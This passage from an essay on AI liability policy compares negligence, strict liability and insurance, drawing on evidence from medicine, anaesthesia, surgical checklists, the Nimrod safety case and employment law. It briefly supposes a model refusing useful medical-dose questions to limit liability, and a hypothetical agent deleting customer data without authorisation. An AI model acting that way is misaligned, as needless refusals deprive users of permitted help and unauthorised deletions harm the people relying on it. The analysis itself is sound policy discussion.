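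On these figures, negligence reduces the insolvency problem but does not solve it. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but here that incentive is far too small. The comprehensive programme would cost $200 million even if it guaranteed that no court would hold the developer liable, while the developer could choose the basic one for $60 million and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

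Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance might do better. If the developer had to insure the full $200 billion at a premium equal to the expected loss, the comprehensive programme would cost $400 million including the premium, and the basic one about $2 billion. The developer would have to pay before anything went wrong, and an insurer would have its own reason to check the safety documents. If no insurer offered an affordable policy, the developer would have to raise the money to cover the risk itself or keep the model off the market. Ramakrishnan points out that general-purpose models have so many uses that their risks are hard to insure, so this requirement could keep useful models off the market too.

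### Benefits the company can't charge for

Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when a system's risks exceed its benefits. That holds if the company receives all the benefits, but not in the earlier example, where the company earned $400,000 and other people gained another $300,000. Weil responds that governments should support these wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting companies leave strangers with the cost of accidents.

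Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't correct the developer's decisions about particular uses. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. Most benefit from the answer, but a few may use it to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, it can save money by making the model refuse, however large its general subsidy. Only a subsidy for answering such questions would change that, and a government would need great expertise to set thousands of these specific subsidies. Under a negligence rule, the developer would be liable only if providing the answer had been unreasonable.

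This objection is convincing for a model that gives information to millions of people, but less convincing for the invented company's agent. Businesses pay for the agent's work, so the company can charge for much of the benefit, and few outsiders gain anything from its ability to delete data without asking. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for unauthorised destructive actions and leave harm from a model's answers to negligence law. The company might then make its agent ask permission too often, but customers would notice and could switch to a competitor, an option that a stranger who loses data doesn't have.

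## What other fields show about liability, safety and paperwork

Doctors, manufacturers and employers have faced the threat of lawsuits for decades, and researchers have studied how they responded. Nobody has yet measured how AI companies respond, but these findings help to check the hypothetical company's arithmetic, in which the threat of liability could justify spending on a useful approval step, a wasteful audit or a certificate that changed nothing.

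### Hospitals where some patients could not sue

*Defensive medicine* is care that doctors provide mainly to avoid lawsuits. It is hard to measure because almost every American patient can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients could not sue over treatment by military doctors in a base hospital. Their relatives treated in the same hospital could sue, and so could active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals.

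Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients treated on base, who couldn't sue, with those treated off base, who could. To account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they also compared the care given in each to patients who could sue in either place. They also studied base hospital closures, which pushed active-duty patients into civilian hospitals. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), both methods showed that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing, and the researchers found no evidence that they died or returned to hospital more often.

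The threat of lawsuits therefore seems to have led doctors to order many tests that did patients little good. These tests were medical care rather than paperwork, but they resemble the hypothetical company's $60,000 audit, which did more to impress jurors than to prevent losses.

The published article calls its evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, which may change how many tests they order, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. Deaths and readmissions would miss some harms, such as a late diagnosis that matters ten years later. A larger problem in applying the result to AI is that the immune doctors belonged to a profession whose standards had developed under the threat of lawsuits. The study shows what happens when that threat is removed for some doctors, which is weak evidence about a field that is still working out its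 standards.

### Why anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthesia is the usual example of liability making people safer. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney) reports that in the early 1980s American anaesthesiologists were 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money insurers paid for patient injuries. Their premiums soared. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started several safety programmes, and the society soon began studying closed malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. According to *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001), the reasoning was that fewer injuries should lead to lower premiums.

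Harvard's hospitals had meanwhile written standards for monitoring patients, and the society adopted similar ones. *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* lists the basic requirements, including the continuous presence of a qualified anaesthetist. The society later also required a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. By 1990 some insurers were offering discounts to anaesthesiologists who followed the standards and used both devices, according to *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990).

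AORN (2005), an association of operating-room nurses, puts the death rate at one in 5,000 surgical patients in the 1980s and one in 200,000 to 300,000 two decades later. Average premiums fell from $30,000 to $20,000 a year.

Liability probably did not cause all of this. Healthcare in Europe's *Anaesthesia is a story of great success* reports 100 deaths per 100,000 patients in the 1940s, 80 in the 1960s and 10 to 30 in the 1970s, so anaesthesia was already becoming much safer before the insurance crisis. The size of the later fall is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic. Robert Lagasse, an American anaesthesiologist, reported in 2002 that two hospital networks had seen about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics in the 1990s, at least 15 times the rate in AORN's comparison.

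The malpractice claims don't show a sudden improvement either. Among 6,894 closed claims, the odds that a claim involved death or permanent brain damage fell by about 5% a year from 1975 to 2000. The trend did not seem to change when oximeters and capnographs came into use around 1986. Claims are an imperfect guide because they don't include a count of the operations that went well. According to APSF's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity*, Cheney thought publicity about the standards had done more than the standards themselves.

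Liability probably sped up an improvement that had other causes. It gave anaesthesiologists a financial reason to study their failures, and the lawsuits left them files to study. The standards also helped because they called for working devices, such as oximeters, which sound an alarm when a patient's oxygen falls whether or not anyone has filled in a form.

### Liability and new products

Manufacturers respond to liability too, but whether they spend more or less on research seems to depend on how much liability they face. In work with Michael Moore, Viscusi compared companies' liability costs, as a share of sales, with their spending on research and development. Spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low, but fell when they were very high. Very high costs may lead a manufacturer to withdraw a product instead of redesigning it. Viscusi cautions that cause and effect are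 hard to separate. More research also doesn't necessarily make products safer.

The same research found higher liability costs in industries with rapid technological change or many patents. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies. Another explanation is that new products cause more accidents until their makers learn how the products fail. Under either explanation, AI developers could expect high liability costs.

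Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that states that capped some damages or reformed product liability had fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents. They estimated that tort reform had prevented 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000, or 1,200 a year. Liability might cause deaths if it makes medicines and safety equipment more expensive. But states choose when to pass such laws, and 1,200 is a small share of the tens of thousands of Americans who died in these accidents each year. Modest differences between states could produce an effect of that size.

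Long-term trends don't settle the argument. American road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, and several other kinds of accidental death also became rarer. Courts only began to adopt strict product liability widely in the 1960s, so something else must explain the earlier decline. Viscusi's evidence supports avoiding ruinous damages against AI developers, but gives little support for protecting them from liability altogether.

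### A checklist on paper and in use

A document can improve safety even if nobody has a lawsuit in mind. One example is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, which surgical teams use for tasks such as confirming the patient's identity and counting sponges. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients before hospitals in eight cities introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11% to 7%.

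Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Complications barely changed. The results are compatible with the odds of death falling by up to about 20%, but not with the halving in the original study.

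Part of the explanation may be that Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with. The original study also had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed to its results. But the checklist itself can evidently help. A later Norwegian trial, which randomised the order in which surgical departments started using it, found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

The studies also measured different things. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff carried out six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported whether they had used the checklist, which a team can do by ticking every box after the operation. Similarly, if an AI deployer reports a 100% approval rate for its agent's deletions, the figure doesn't show whether anyone looked at the deletions.

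### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot duct. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a set of documents meant to identify its hazards and show that somebody had dealt with them. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why those documents had missed the danger.

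The review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct. It gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

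Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described the result as "paper safety" in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Very few of the engineers and crew at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave knew how the disaster had ended, so hindsight may have made the fire risk look more obvious than it was. But anybody could have found the unread reports and the open hazards on the day of the sign-off. The review covered only one disaster, so it doesn't show how many other safety cases were equally empty. However, an earlier inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints. One came from a former railway inspector, who said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" rather than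 check what was happening on the ground.

The Nimrod's paperwork came mainly from a regulation, not from fear of lawsuits, so reducing liability wouldn't be enough to rid AI companies of empty documents. Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable when used properly. He wanted the ministry to write shorter ones itself, with help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

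Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, suggest how such documents can make work more dangerous. A contract or company rule often forbids work to start until somebody has written a plan or risk assessment. They call a document that removes this obstacle an *enabling device*. Once it exists, people may believe they have managed the risk and start managing the document instead. At the invented company, somebody might have kept asking about the two deletions if a launch form marked "Residual risk low. Approved" had not made the question appear closed.

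The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Audits may not catch it. Peter Bateman, in the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarises other research by Hutchinson as finding that safety audits did more to reassure companies than to uncover serious problems.

### Judges who took policies at face value

Courts could discourage empty documents by checking whether the measures they describe work. In employment law, American judges often didn't check. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied how judges treated employers' compliance structures, such as anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures, in a random sample of 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read every ruling and recorded where the judge had *deferred* to a structure, meaning that the judge took it as evidence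 against discrimination without properly examining whether it worked.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which used the same rulings, found that judges deferred more often as these structures became common. In the trial courts, 20% to 30% of rulings in the 1970s and 1980s involved deference, and the share rose to over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

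In one case, a woman said that her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to complain to him first and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the first flaw but still ruled for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and colleagues also found that an employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure that a judge accepted without examination. That is nearly as large a difference as for each structure that a judge examined and found adequate, where the odds were about 70% lower.

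Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards, and written rulings can't show which came first. But the pattern held in comparisons of rulings by the same judge. It also held among 450 rulings on employers' requests for summary judgment, where judges are supposed to draw inferences in the employee's favour. The sample ends in 1999, and judges may have become more sceptical since.

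Mock jurors in the car and audit experiments sometimes punished defendants for their documents, but these judges rewarded employers for theirs. Defensive paperwork may be most useful to an AI company before trial, when a certificate might help persuade a judge that no reasonable jury could find the company careless. But judges may defer less to paperwork in AI cases. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when judges had to rule on things they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. In an AI case, an expert can test whether a database blocks unapproved deletions, although a judge who finds the test results hard to follow might still rely on the certificate.

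Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minorities in management. Diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. Unlike most training programmes, the agreements made employers answer for results.

### Can insurers tell safety from paper?

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's accidents might examine a safety file more carefully than a busy judge would. Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. Insurers there had decades of claims data and could easily check whether an operating room had an oximeter.

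Many insurers have chosen to avoid AI risks. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI. In April 2026 Corey Gray and Jon Mills, who write about compliance, published an article titled "AI Insurance Exists. Getting It Is the Hard Part." An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect a customer's agent.

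A few companies sell specialised AI insurance. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses the AI system, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with certification. Its standard for agents, AIUC-1, requires technical tests at least every three months and a review of the company's policies. In early 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate. An AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence than a certificate for a management system because the testing is repeated, but an agent that changes every week would go through about 13 versions between tests.

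Insurers can't learn much from one customer's record. Even without an approval step, the invented company has a 37% chance of a year with no serious loss, compared with 82% with the step. An insurer could learn much more from a hundred similar companies, because it would expect about 100 losses a year without the step and 20 with it. But many agents run on the same few models, so one bad update could cause losses at all hundred companies at once. Insurers have given this risk as a reason for staying out of the market.

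Liability insurers pay for claims against the company, not for every loss its customers suffer. On the invented figures used earlier, paperwork alone cuts the company's expected liability from $900,000 to $300,000 a year. An insurer could therefore offer a discount of up to $600,000 for paperwork, even though it prevents no deletions. Approval would earn another $200,000 off, but it costs $250,000 more than the paperwork, so the company would still choose paperwork. Insurance that compensates the customer for lost data regardless of fault would correct this, because paperwork could no longer reduce what the insurer pays.

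Insurers also have to rely on what customers tell them. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers found only after a ransomware attack that the manufacturer had used it just for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy. The cancellation protected Travelers but did not help anyone the attack had hurt.

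In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubted that insurers generally do much to make their customers safer. Research into prevention is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. An insurer can often make more money by pricing a risk suitably than by reducing it. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Viscusi describes how product liability premiums rose sharply in the mid-1980s, though products did not appear to have become more dangerous. If an AI company's premium doubled in such a year, the increase would not show that its agent had become riskier.

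Insurers are most likely to help when they can verify a precaution themselves, such as a block on unapproved deletions, and must pay for the loss if it fails. The specialised policies are promising, but no public claims record yet shows whether certified agents cause less harm.

### When documents tracked safety

In these fields, documents were most closely tied to safety when somebody compared them with results. Anaesthesiologists studied injuries, and the first checklist researchers counted complications. AI companies could do this more easily than either group, because an agent can log every command. But few publish what they find, and nobody runs an equivalent of the closed claims project for agents. Insurers could start one with files from settled cases, but the cyber-incident interviews suggest lawyers may have kept the most useful analysis out of those files.

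Requiring a control that worked without further paperwork also helped, as the anaesthesia standards did. Such controls work well for agent actions like deletions and payments, since the database or bank can refuse anything a person hasn't approved. They work badly for harms with no single step to block, such as an agent gradually misleading a customer.

The people doing the work had to know the document and use it. The Nimrod's crews never saw their safety case, and many deployers are in a similar position because the developer runs the tests while the deployer chooses the permissions. A deployer could fix part of this by writing its own short risk assessment. Och advises companies to ensure their AI policies are "demonstrably implemented", which for an agent means being able to show its settings as well as the policy.

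An independent reviewer also had to read the document and be able to reject it. QinetiQ had that role but didn't read the reports. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are a more encouraging example of independent review, but few agents get any published outside review.

Finally, the document had to describe the system people were actually using. This was easier for an oximeter, which works much the same way on every patient, than it is for an agent whose model, tools and permissions keep changing. But unlike the Nimrod's engineers, an AI company that has built a set of 10,000 test tasks can rerun them automatically after each update, and hold back the new version if the agent deletes something it shouldn't.
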